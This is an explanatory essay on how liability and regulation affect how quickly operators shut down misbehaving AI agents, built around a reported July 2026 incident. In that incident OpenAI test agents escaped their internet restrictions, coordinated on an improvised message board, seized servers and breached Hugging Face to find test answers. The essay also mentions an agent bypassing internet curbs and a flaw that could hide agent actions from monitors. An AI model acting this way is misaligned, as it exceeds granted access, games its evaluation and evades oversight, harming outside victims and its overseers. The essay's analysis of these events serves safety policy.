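# Liability and the speed of AI emergency shutdowns: how civil liability compares with regulation

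## Who can shut down an AI system, and what happened in July 2026

An emergency shutdown of an AI system means stopping or restricting it quickly because it may be causing serious harm. Large AI models run on specialised chips in data centres, and an operator, meaning a company that controls those machines, can stop what runs on them. The operator may be a landlord that owns the building, a cloud provider that rents out computers, or a developer (a company that trains an AI model and decides how to release it) that runs its own data centre.

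Shutdowns matter more now that developers use models as agents. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, which it uses over many steps without a person approving each one. It can do damage while nobody is watching, and the damage can grow by the hour. The operator must decide whether to stop it, often with little evidence. Stopping it also costs money, because the same machines serve paying customers or run expensive research, and some shutdowns are prompted by false alarms.

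The law can push an operator to act sooner by making it compensate people harmed by its delay. A government can also require or order a shutdown directly. How well either works depends on what operators know about the systems on their machines and how selectively they can shut those systems down.

### What each kind of operator can see

A data-centre landlord supplies space, electricity, cooling and usually network connections to tenants who bring their own computers. It can measure how much power each tenant draws and how much traffic crosses the connections it provides. However, a cluster training a model and a cluster breaking into a bank's systems can look much alike on an electricity meter. The landlord can open a breaker or unplug a cable, but it has no login on its tenants' machines, so it cannot stop one program without disrupting others.

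A cloud provider owns the computers and rents them out, often by the hour. It knows who holds each account, how they pay, which machines they use and where their traffic goes. It can suspend the account, or stop a single virtual machine or container, the sealed-off compartments in which customers run their software. It generally doesn't monitor what happens inside these compartments, since customers want confidentiality and contracts usually promise it. The monitoring that providers advertise is meant to detect hardware faults. CoreWeave, a cloud provider that specialises in AI, describes on its product pages a system that checks every server continuously and replaces failing ones automatically. Such a system could miss an attack, because the servers involved may be working normally.

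In March 2024, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud providers could help regulators by securing their infrastructure, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules against violators. They pointed out that providers already hold most of the information needed to tell whether a workload is training a model or running a finished one, and how much computing it has used, without exposing the customer's data. Those facts help a government find out who is building very large models, but they are much less useful to an engineer who has to decide whether a particular agent is attacking somebody.

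A developer that runs its own model can see the most. It has the instructions the model received, the commands the model issued and, for models that reason in text before acting, the reasoning. It can stop a single job or stop a model everywhere it runs. But a large developer produces far more of these records than any staff could read, so what it notices depends on which automated monitors it has built and where it has switched them on.

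One AI system can have several operators at different layers. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 incident, its research environment that summer ran partly on public cloud services. OpenAI controlled the jobs, and another company owned at least some of the machines that ran them.

### From one account to a whole building

| Shutdown | Who can carry it out | What else it stops |
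|---|---|---|
| Revoking a password or access key | Whoever issued the key | Everyone else who relied on the same key |
| Suspending an account | Cloud provider, or a developer that sells access to its model | All the customer's other work |
| Stopping one job | Developer; cloud provider, if the job has its own virtual machine or container | Unsaved progress in that job |
| Cutting network access | Any operator | Work that needs outside data or software; the model may go on running |
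| Withdrawing a model | Developer | Every product and experiment that uses the model |
| Taking a cluster offline | Developer or cloud provider | Every job on the cluster |
| Cutting power to a hall or building | Landlord, or a developer that owns the building | Every tenant in it, including those with no connection to AI |

To use the narrow shutdowns near the top, someone has to know which key, account or job is at fault. The wide ones require much less information. A landlord who has heard only that something in the building is dangerous can still cut the power, but this also shuts down every tenant who isn't at fault. So the operator who knows the least also has the broadest shutdown, and that operator's false alarms do the most harm to other people.

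A shutdown also reaches only the machines the operator controls. If an agent has taken over someone else's computer, that computer remains compromised after the operator stops the agent. The computer's owner can disconnect it, but this does not stop the agent.

### Civil liability, negligence, strict liability and regulation

Civil liability is the legal duty to compensate people one has harmed, who can sue to enforce it. If a pipe bursts in an upstairs flat and the water ruins the ceiling below, the downstairs neighbour can claim the cost of the ceiling from the owner upstairs. Under negligence, the more common form of liability, the owner pays only if she took less than reasonable care, for instance if she heard dripping on Monday but didn't close the valve until Thursday. Under strict liability, she pays however careful she was, even if a plumber had checked the pipe every year and she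 closed the valve within a minute.

Regulators can enforce a rule without a lawsuit, and sometimes before any harm has occurred. For example, a building code may require a shutoff valve in every flat, and an inspector can fine an owner who lacks one even if nothing has leaked. Shutdown duties that legislators write for AI companies, such as those in the AI Kill Switch Act, are regulation in this sense.

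Water does more damage the longer it runs, so the owner who knows about the leak and fears a lawsuit has good reason to shut off the water quickly. If she is away on holiday and doesn't know the pipe has burst, she won't come home any sooner because she fears a lawsuit, though she might have installed a leak alarm before she left for that reason.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test named ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the models with reduced safeguards to measure the most they could do, and it meant to keep them off the internet. Agents running on two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, reached the internet anyway. They broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to share, to look for answers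 to the test. The research model carried out most of this activity.

People at OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published on August 26, reports that in late May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The message board was on an internal server that supplied software packages. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a systematic search of a network for openings into other machines. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and to the message board. The people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

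Late on July 4, the agents' activity overloaded the package server and brought it down. After another alert on July 5, responders this time found that the agents had taken administrator control of the server. The responders took it offline the same day, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the server and closed the route the agents had discovered. The cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents were on the public internet again. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the message board or understand the significance of communication between agents. The people deciding whether the repair was enough had not been told what one part of the company had seen in May and another in June.

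The next company involved was the cloud provider Modal. One of its customers was running an application there, connected with a related cybersecurity test, that anyone on the internet could reach without logging in. On July 9 an agent took control of the application, and over the following days the agents used it as a base for their work against Hugging Face. OpenAI quotes Modal's confirmation that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way," meaning that the agents stayed inside one customer's container. From Modal's side, that container was running code, as customers' containers normally do. OpenAI's chronology does not mention Modal noticing or stopping the takeover. If Modal had suspended the customer, the agents would have lost this base but kept running at OpenAI.

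They reached Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday, July 11. By July 13 they had run code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, reports that software using a language model to sort security alerts picked out the attack. By then the company had closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines and begun replacing credentials. It could tell from more than 17,000 recorded events that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole campaign, but it did not know which model was behind the attack or whose model it was.

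OpenAI read the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to ask whether the attack had exposed any of OpenAI's data. The tests were still running, and the agents had by then turned back to OpenAI's internal network.

At 12:03 on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials on the package server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In that time, agents gained full control of a server in OpenAI's cloud and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Nothing yet connected this activity with Hugging Face. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after a break-in on its systems, and that it had found the name of OpenAI's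 package server while investigating. OpenAI learned from this reply that its own models were responsible. OpenAI (2026) announced the incident on July 21.

OpenAI still had models to shut down after the runs stopped. By July 23 it believed it had shut down every workload using that family of research models, and on July 25 it stopped all remaining training and use of the model at fault. On July 29, ten days after the alert, it found one more saved version from the same family and shut that down too.

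Some published dates for these events differ. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference in August, dates the repairs to July 4 and OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to July 16. The later technical report gives July 5–6 and July 17, and is probably more reliable because it times many events to the minute. Tom's Hardware counted ten days between the weekend of the attack and OpenAI telling Hugging Face, but it was nine by OpenAI's dates.

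### What a price on delay could have changed

Hugging Face knew it was under attack and had every reason to act fast, but it could shut down only its own servers. OpenAI could stop the models, but by its own account, the people who would have had to give the order did not know between July 8 and July 19 that there was anything to stop. A charge for delay, however large, could not have shortened those eleven days, because nobody was deciding whether to delay.

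At other moments the company did make a deliberate decision. On June 27 staff knew that agents were misbehaving and chose to let the run continue. On July 7 the company restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had seized control of a server. It might have been more cautious both times if it had expected to pay for the consequences, but how much more is hard to say. Staff saw what looked like misuse of an internal machine, and the fear of being sued by outsiders makes people more careful only if they can imagine an outsider getting hurt.

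Liability had more potential to affect how closely OpenAI monitored its agents. The company already had monitors that read its models' reasoning for signs of trouble. It ran them on many of its training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, since it applies a system expanded after the incident to events that OpenAI had by then studied closely. Even so, OpenAI could have closed the gap in its monitoring by spending more. It has acknowledged that meeting the higher security standards it set for its research environments brought great cost and delays to its frontier research. A developer that expects to pay for the harm its agents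 do to strangers has a reason to accept such expense and delay that other developers lack.

Under negligence, a company that saw a warning and ignored it is easier to blame than one that never looked, so a badly designed rule could reward ignorance unless courts treat a failure to monitor as careless in itself. Whether anyone is liable for the July incident is unsettled. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted that the incident would raise questions of liability, and noted that Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source.

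OpenAI has widened its monitoring. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on November 18, 2026, the company now monitors its frontier models in most settings, including all internal deployments where they use tools, and trains them without live internet access.

### How fast a developer can now stop a job

On November 9, 2026, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central off-switch for its research machines. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Control Room*. Every research job gets an identification number. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether that number still has permission, which it loses once someone ends the job. Stopping a job therefore doesn't depend on the job's own code, which researchers write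 and change constantly. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that the delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache that stores permissions briefly to handle the volume of requests, and that all requests fail if Control Room itself fails. Control Room covers research, and OpenAI's public services have separate tools for taking a model down.

The 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the instruction, so they exclude the time people take to notice a problem and decide what to do. In September, before OpenAI announced the system, a research model in training got past its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person was looking at the case three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not,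 and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped."

Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had adopted a rule that responders to its most severe alerts should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. If the September alert was in that class, the people handling it exceeded the limit by about two hours, even though they had the evidence and full power to stop the run.

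## The operator's choice between stopping and waiting

If OpenAI had expected to pay for whatever its agent did during those two and a half hours in September 2026, it would have had more reason to hurry. A simple model can set out the few quantities that determine how much more.

### A model of the choice

An operator that receives an alert can stop the system or let it run. Let

- p be the chance that the emergency is real;
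- D be the harm, in dollars, that stopping now would prevent if the emergency is real;
- C be the cost of stopping, such as lost revenue and wasted computing, which the operator bears even if the alarm is false;
- q be the share of D that the operator expects to pay if it lets the system run.

Stopping prevents pD of harm on average, so society gains from it when pD exceeds C, or equivalently when p exceeds C/D. The operator would have paid only a share q of that harm, so it gains only when pqD exceeds C, which means p must exceed C/(qD), a threshold 1/q times as high.

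Suppose D is $500 million, C is $5 million and q is 5%. Society's threshold is 5/500, or 1%. If the emergency is real, the operator expects to pay 5% of $500 million, or $25 million, so its threshold is 5/25, or 20%. If p starts at 1% and doubles every hour as evidence comes in, it reaches 20% after about 4.3 hours, so the operator stops about 4.3 hours too late. If the harm builds up at a steady $10 million an hour for 50 hours, the delay costs the victims $43 million.

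| Share the operator expects to pay (q) | Operator's threshold for p | Delay | Harm during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 6.6 hours | $66 million |
| 5% | 20% | 4.3 hours | $43 million |
| 10% | 10% | 3.3 hours | $33 million |
| 25% | 4% | 2 hours | $20 million |
| 50% | 2% | 1 hour | $10 million |
| 100% | 1% | None | None |

The delay is the time p takes to double, multiplied by log₂(1/q). Each doubling of q therefore saves an hour. Going from 5% to 10% saves as much time as going from 50% to 100%, so if operators now expect to pay very little, even a modest rise could help a good deal. Below 1%, the operator would let the system run even if it were certain that the emergency was real. (The table treats D as fixed. In fact D shrinks as the harm occurs, which makes the operator slightly later still.)

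The 5% is invented, but q can easily be that low. If victims have a 50% chance of finding out who was responsible and a 20% chance of then winning in court, and winners collect half their loss, q is 5%. Hugging Face, for example, didn't know whose model was behind the July attack when it published its account. US courts have often refused to hold manufacturers liable for failing to recall a lawful product (Bexis 2024, on a drug and device law blog). Most US courts also reduce an award by the victim's own share of the fault, according to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), so a victim with poor security could recover less. An operator also can't pay out more than it has.

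The operator's choice depends on the q it expects when the alert arrives, years before any verdict. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants courts to make AI companies pay for the full risk they impose on others, argues from this that juries can be wrong in individual cases as long as their awards roughly track the risk and aren't systematically too high or too low. He made the argument in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*.

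### Stopping has to lower the bill

The model assumes that an operator escapes the expected liability by stopping. Economists have found that this isn't always true of manufacturers that recall dangerous products. In *Product Recall and Liability*, Hua found that when a manufacturer owes the same for injuries whether or not it has recalled the product, it may recall less often than would be best for society. In a 2004 draft, *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, Ben-Shahar goes further, concluding that manufacturers may leave a dangerous product on sale longer when the liability that remains after a recall is more severe.

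An AI operator can usually shut down its system more easily than a manufacturer can recall a product, because it controls the machines and doesn't have to persuade customers to return anything. But a shutdown can still create liability, because an investigation usually follows and may turn up earlier victims. While investigating the July attack, OpenAI found four other services that its agents had breached (Forlini, *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, 2026). By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

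Suppose that stopping would reveal earlier harm for which the operator expects to pay $10 million. The operator now gains from stopping only when pqD exceeds $15 million, so its threshold rises from 20% to 60% and its delay from 4.3 hours to 5.9. Doubling all damages would lower the threshold only to 50%, instead of halving it as before, because the expected payment for the earlier harm would double too. A rule that reduced damages for operators who stopped and disclosed promptly would speed up shutdowns more than a general increase in damages.

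### Negligence and strict liability by the hour

Suppose an agent begins doing $10 million of harm an hour at midnight, and a court later decides that a reasonable operator would have stopped it at 3 a.m. To compare the two liability rules alone, assume that victims recover everything the law allows them. The operator then owes the following:

| Time of shutdown | Strict liability | Negligence, if it pays for all the harm | Negligence, if it pays only for harm after 3 a.m. |
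|---|---|---|---|
| 2 a.m. | $20 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| 3 a.m. | $30 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| 4 a.m. | $40 million | $40 million | $10 million |

Under strict liability, the operator saves $10 million for each hour sooner it stops. It doesn't have to guess how a court will judge its conduct.

Under negligence, the operator has no legal reason to stop at 2 a.m. rather than just before 3. Its liability from 3 a.m. onward depends on how the court treats causation. If the court holds a late operator liable for all the harm since midnight, liability jumps from zero to $30 million at the deadline and then rises by $10 million an hour. If the court finds that the operator's carelessness caused only the harm after 3 a.m., liability rises from zero with no jump. Lawyers and economists have long recognised that causation works differently under the two rules, and *Causation and Forseeability*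 (Ben-Shahar, 1997), an encyclopedia entry, treats them separately.

The operator also doesn't know at midnight that the court will choose 3 a.m., only that the chance of having waited too long rises with every hour. If damages jump at the deadline, a nervous operator may stop well before it on weak evidence, causing more false alarms, while an optimistic one may gamble on a lenient jury. Weil's point about juries therefore applies better to the size of an award than to a deadline, where an error of an hour can change the damages from nothing to the whole harm, or the reverse. A clear standard, such as a fixed time for checking an alert, would make the jump easier to anticipate.

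Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), an early economic comparison of the two rules, considers only how well each reduces accident losses. It leaves out the costs of the legal system and, like the model here, assumes that everyone cares only about average gains and losses. The choice is less clear in practice, and even in theory neither rule reliably produces the right amount of care, according to Justia's *Liability Rules in Principle*.

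Before any alert arrives, strict liability discourages dangerous tests more than negligence does. A developer that answers every alert on time owes nothing under negligence, however many dangerous tests it runs, whereas under strict liability each test adds to the damages it can expect to pay. But a good off-switch can weaken this effect. Spier (2011), in *Product Safety, Buybacks, and the Post-Sale Duty to Warn*, studied a strictly liable manufacturer that can buy back a product after discovering its risks. The manufacturer buys back too little, and having that option also gives it less reason to design a safe product. A developer that can stop any job in seconds might likewise put less effort into containing its agents.

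### The temptation not to know

An operator can act on an alert only if it has paid for a monitor. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of an incident that would do $10 million of harm an hour for 50 hours if nobody noticed, and that a monitor would let the operator stop it after one hour. The monitor would then prevent $490 million of harm in a year with an incident, or $49 million a year on average.

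With strict liability and a q of 5%, the monitor cuts the operator's expected liability from $2.5 million a year to $50,000. The operator would buy it for $2 million but not for $3 million, although its benefit to society would far exceed either price. A higher q would close the gap between the operator's benefit and society's, and it also shortens the delay.

Under a version of negligence that holds operators liable only if they knew of the danger, an operator without a monitor owes nothing. If it buys one, it pays for the equipment and for investigating false alarms, and a plaintiff can now accuse it of ignoring a warning. This rule gives the operator no reason to monitor, however high the damages. Courts that treat the lack of a monitor as carelessness remove most of the incentive to go without one, but they then face the difficult question of how much monitoring is reasonable. OpenAI's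 *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new monitoring requires roughly 20% of the computing used to run the models it watches. A monitor can also fail. The Straits Times reported that in a pilot review earlier in 2026, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring.

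Strict liability doesn't remove the temptation entirely. Lee, in *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, studied sellers who are strictly liable for harm that nobody could have known about in advance. These sellers have a reason to test their products secretly, so they can drop or fix a harmful one before the public notices. They also have a reason to test too little, in case a whistleblower leaks a bad result. Ben-Shahar's draft likewise concludes that product liability discourages manufacturers from learning more about products already in use. An AI company's equivalent of the leaked test is a log showing that staff saw an alert and let the job continue. Fear of such a log could discourage companies from keeping records under either rule, particularly where victims might never find out who had harmed them without those records.

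### When waiting is the right choice

The base example leaves out the value of what the operator could learn while it waits. In practice, responders investigate alerts, and many turn out to be false. The steady doubling of p describes a real emergency, whereas in a false alarm p would usually fall as evidence came in.

Suppose an hour's investigation will show for certain whether the emergency is real, and let p be the probability that it is. If the operator waits and the emergency is real, the victims lose $10 million during that hour and the operator then spends $5 million on the shutdown. If the alarm is false, nobody loses anything. Waiting therefore costs society p × $15 million on average, while stopping at once costs a certain $5 million, so waiting is better for society if p is below 33%. The operator bears only 5% of the victims' $10 million loss, so waiting costs it p × $5.5 million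 on average, and it prefers to wait whenever p is below 91%.

In this version, liability changes the decision only when p is between 33% and 91%. If an alert has a 1% chance of being real, even an operator that would pay for all the harm should investigate before stopping the system. The 1% threshold in the base example fits emergencies that leave no time to learn more. If the whole $500 million would be lost within the first hour, for example, society's threshold returns to 1%.

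An operator can also shorten its investigations by having people on call who know the system and can read its logs. In July, OpenAI took five and a half hours to go from an alert to the first shutdowns. An operator that pays for a larger share of the harm gains more from each hour it cuts from the investigation, including in the many cases where it is right to investigate first.

### The engineer on duty

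The company pays the damages, but an employee decides whether to stop or wait. If she stops a training run needlessly, her colleagues lose a night's work and know by morning who was responsible. If she waits and an outsider is harmed, a lawsuit may reach the company years later, and she won't pay the damages. So even if the company's q is 100%, its employees may act as though it were close to zero.

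Making her personally liable would be a poor remedy, because she can't install a monitor or redesign a network in the middle of the night. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in current law, where the person who approves an AI agent's last step is exposed to liability but the designer of the component that misled the agent is not. It argues that any party that could reduce the harm but faces no liability will tend to spend too little on preventing it. In a shutdown, that party may be the manager who decided which jobs to monitor.

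Someone woken by an alert also probably doesn't estimate p or calculate expected losses. People under pressure tend to follow the procedure they have, ask someone senior, or wait to see what others do. If so, liability affects speed mainly through decisions that executives make months earlier with lawyers and accountants. These decisions determine who may stop a job without permission, how long an investigation may last, and what happens when it is inconclusive.

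OpenAI's August 2026 rule settles the last two of these. It requires a pause 30 minutes after a severe alert unless the alert has proved false. Responders don't have to judge whether p is 5% or 50%, and an engineer who follows the rule can cite it to colleagues who lost their work. The company also aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. If both limits hold, about an hour passes between the first sign and a pause, during which the harm would reach $10 million at the rate in the example.

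Companies can also make the shutdown cheaper. If the operator in the base example could stop the one suspicious job for $250,000 instead of $5 million, its threshold would drop from 20% to 1%, and it would stop at once with no change in the law. Control Room, OpenAI's central off-switch, allows this kind of narrower stop. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, it cuts a job off from the model but can leave the rest of the research program running. This may make it easier to resume after a false alarm. A monitoring system can also trigger the stop without waiting for a person. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not said how often false alerts have led to a stop, so it is hard to tell how readily the company uses the switch.

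Plans can also fail, as in September, when the automatic stop didn't work and staff may have assumed that the run was allowed to continue because it was still going. Another kind of plan worked better that month. OpenAI had written a safety case, a structured argument for why the training was safe, which assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. When the model did reach it, the argument no longer held. The company first stopped the run and then, citing the gap in its controls, paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Writing down the assumptions beforehand gave managers something more definite to act on than a probability. A week later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured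 safety documentation before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.

A company can also rewrite or reinterpret its own plan. In its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI promised to halt development of any model that reached a "Critical" level of risk until it had specified adequate safeguards. The promise was voluntary, and experts thought the models in the July incident might already have reached that level, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). A company that expects to pay for the harm has a financial reason to keep such a promise even when doing so is inconvenient.

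### Why OpenAI paused in August and September 2026

OpenAI slowed its research that summer although no court had ordered it to pay anything. Right after the July incident, it suspended research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then cleared the jobs to resume one by one. On August 18 it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run was still on hold, as was much of the work on Astra, an upcoming model that it thought might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The September pause lasted until October 1. In the incident that led to it, the agent had sent about 20 questions to the outside chatbot. OpenAI called this incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones.

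The company therefore gave up far more than a few hours of computing, the second time over an incident with no known victim. It had several reasons to do so apart from lawsuits. Its investigation of the July attack had used 3 million hours on specialised chips, which Forlini valued at between $4 million and $15 million, although OpenAI may have taken the computing from its existing research budget. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would want to know whether they could trust it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that constant monitoring of agents' logs "sounds like 101." CPO Magazine reported that politicians were again threatening to step in.

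The model can include reputation as V, the value a company expects to lose if the public learns that it let a real emergency continue. The operator then stops when p(qD + V) exceeds C. With V at $75 million, the threshold in the base example falls from 20% to 5% and the delay from 4.3 hours to 2.3. For a company worth $500 billion, a 0.1% fall in value is $500 million, equal to the entire harm in the example. A developer about to list its shares could have more to fear from the stock market than from any court, and might stop sooner than society needs.

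Reputation is probably part of why OpenAI paused, but relying on it would be a mistake. OpenAI also had a reputation to protect in June, when its staff let a misbehaving run continue and its monitors did not cover the cybersecurity tests. Publicity seems to have changed its behaviour mainly after the harm was done. The company also faced possible lawsuits and criminal charges all summer, so the pauses can't show what reputation would have achieved alone. V counts only if the public finds out. A little-known data-centre landlord may have almost no reputation to lose, and an operator that expects to keep an incident secret has a reason to avoid a conspicuous shutdown.

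Competition raises C because a developer that pauses alone may lose customers and researchers to companies that keep going. Days before OpenAI announced its August pause, its closest rival, Anthropic, had argued that its own safeguards were solid enough for it to carry on, and Axios described OpenAI as the one to "blink first," according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Liability that applied to all developers would not remove that risk, but it would make waiting more expensive for the rivals too.

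## Whether the law makes an operator pay for harm caused by delay

Fear of lawsuits can make an operator shut down an AI system faster only if victims could win those lawsuits. In the United States, a claim over a late shutdown would mostly fall under tort law, the largely judge-made law on wrongful harm, which differs from state to state. Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers, according to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026). To win a negligence suit, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused a harm that the law compensates.

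Many of the early AI lawsuits concern what chatbots told their users, so lawyers must rely mainly on older cases that don't involve AI to judge whether a claim over delay is likely to succeed.

Suppose that at midnight an agent breaks into a hospital's network and starts disabling its records system. At 4 a.m. a nurse who can't open a patient's allergy record gives her a drug that injures her. The agent runs until 6 a.m., and the attack costs the hospital $3 million in cancelled operations and consultants' fees. The operator could be any of the following:

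- a data-centre landlord, which sees only that its tenant's computers are drawing their usual power;
- a cloud provider, which gets a telephone call at 1 a.m. from the hospital's security manager, naming the network address behind the attack;
- a developer running its own model in its own data centre, whose monitor reports the break-in to an engineer at 1 a.m.

### Duty and the rule on rescue

US law generally doesn't require anyone to rescue a stranger, so a strong swimmer who watches a stranger drown isn't liable to the family, even if the rescue would have been easy. But people whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owe a duty to take reasonable care, according to the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law that US courts often follow. The developer owes this duty because it set the agent running. Ramakrishnan applies the rule even to models that a company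 uses only internally. In California, a 2025 statute, AB 316, bars developers from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

A cloud provider would say that it was a bystander to a customer's attack. The law usually doesn't require bystanders to protect others, but it does require this of some people who control the source of a danger, such as parents and employers. The Restatement doesn't list cloud providers among them, but a California appeals court recognized a similar duty for landlords in *Uccello v. Laudenslayer* (1975). It held that a landlord could owe a duty to a child attacked by a tenant's dog if he actually knew the dog was dangerous and could have ended the tenancy to get rid of it. He had no duty to inspect the property for dangerous animals.

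By that reasoning, the data-centre landlord owes the hospital nothing, because it could not tell from steady power use that anything was wrong. The cloud provider is more like the landlord who knows about the dog, at least once it has confirmed the caller's report. The provider owns the machine, and its terms of service will normally let it suspend a customer who attacks others.

Florida courts ask similar questions. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's suicide, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida said that a duty arises when an activity creates a foreseeable risk to others and the defendant is in a position to control that risk. Renting out powerful computers creates some foreseeable risk of misuse, and suspending an account is one way to control it. But Sayidali notes in *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* that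 states test foreseeability differently and that Florida sets a low threshold. The same telephone call might therefore create a duty in one state and not in another.

If a provider's duty depends on what it knows, the provider also has a reason to avoid learning about misuse. Courts could weaken that reason by treating the provider as knowing whatever competent staff handling reports of misuse would have learned.

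### Breach: the Hand formula applied to minutes

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank. The employee responsible for it had been away for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. In the stop-or-wait model, an operator that would bear all the harm makes the same comparison.

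For a delay measured in minutes, the precaution is to stop now instead of investigating a little longer. The earlier example of a one-hour investigation assumed that a shutdown costs $5 million and that a real emergency does $10 million of harm an hour. On those figures, an investigation of t hours costs p × $(10t + 5) million on average, where p is again the chance that the emergency is real. Waiting is reasonable while this average is less than the $5 million cost of stopping at once.

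| Length of the investigation | Waiting is reasonable if the chance of a real emergency is below |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 75% |
| 30 minutes | 50% |
| 1 hour | 33% |
| 5.5 hours | 8% |

The last row is the time OpenAI took on July 19 to go from an alert to the first shutdowns. The table shows how quickly a long investigation becomes hard to justify, but not whether OpenAI was careless, because the dollar figures are invented. The standard is stricter when a shutdown costs less, so a developer that builds a precise off-switch loses one of its best excuses for waiting. If the operator can stop just the one suspicious job for $250,000, even a 10-minute investigation is reasonable only when the chance of a real emergency is below 13%.

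Juries rarely do this arithmetic. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. The hospital's lawyers would look for something more concrete, such as OpenAI's 30-minute limit on investigating severe alerts. Courts generally let jurors consider a company's own safety rules but don't treat those rules as the legal standard. Considering the rules makes the deadline more predictable, but it may tempt companies to write looser ones.

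The developer in the example would struggle to defend five hours of inaction after a specific report of a break-in. The cloud provider has a better excuse for the first few minutes, since a competitor or an extortionist could make the same call to get a customer shut down. But the provider could call the hospital back on its published number and check whether the customer's machine was sending traffic there. If nobody was on duty to do so before 6 a.m., the hospital could argue that leaving the desk unstaffed was itself careless.

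The case against the landlord is very weak. An electricity meter gives little reason to suspect an emergency, and the burden of cutting the power includes the losses of every other tenant. Even if the hospital had also telephoned the landlord, the landlord might reasonably have spent the time trying to reach the tenant instead of cutting the power.

Hand also wrote the opinion in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), which concerned tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios, so they missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can be careless if it is slow to adopt an available device. The same argument would apply to a developer that left its cybersecurity tests unmonitored because its competitors did. This argument is the most direct legal answer to an operator that prefers not to know about problems,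 although a victim still has to show that the missing monitor was affordable and would have worked.

### Which harm the delay caused

If a reasonable developer would have stopped the agent by 1:30 a.m., the patient's injury at 4 a.m. came after the deadline. The hospital's $3 million is harder to divide, because its consultants would have charged for much of their work even if the attack had ended at 1:30, and some operations may already have been impossible to save.

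The cloud provider can also object that if the agent was only using one of the provider's machines as a base, it might have carried on from somewhere else after a suspension. The provider's delay would then have caused only the harm that the agent could not have done without that base.

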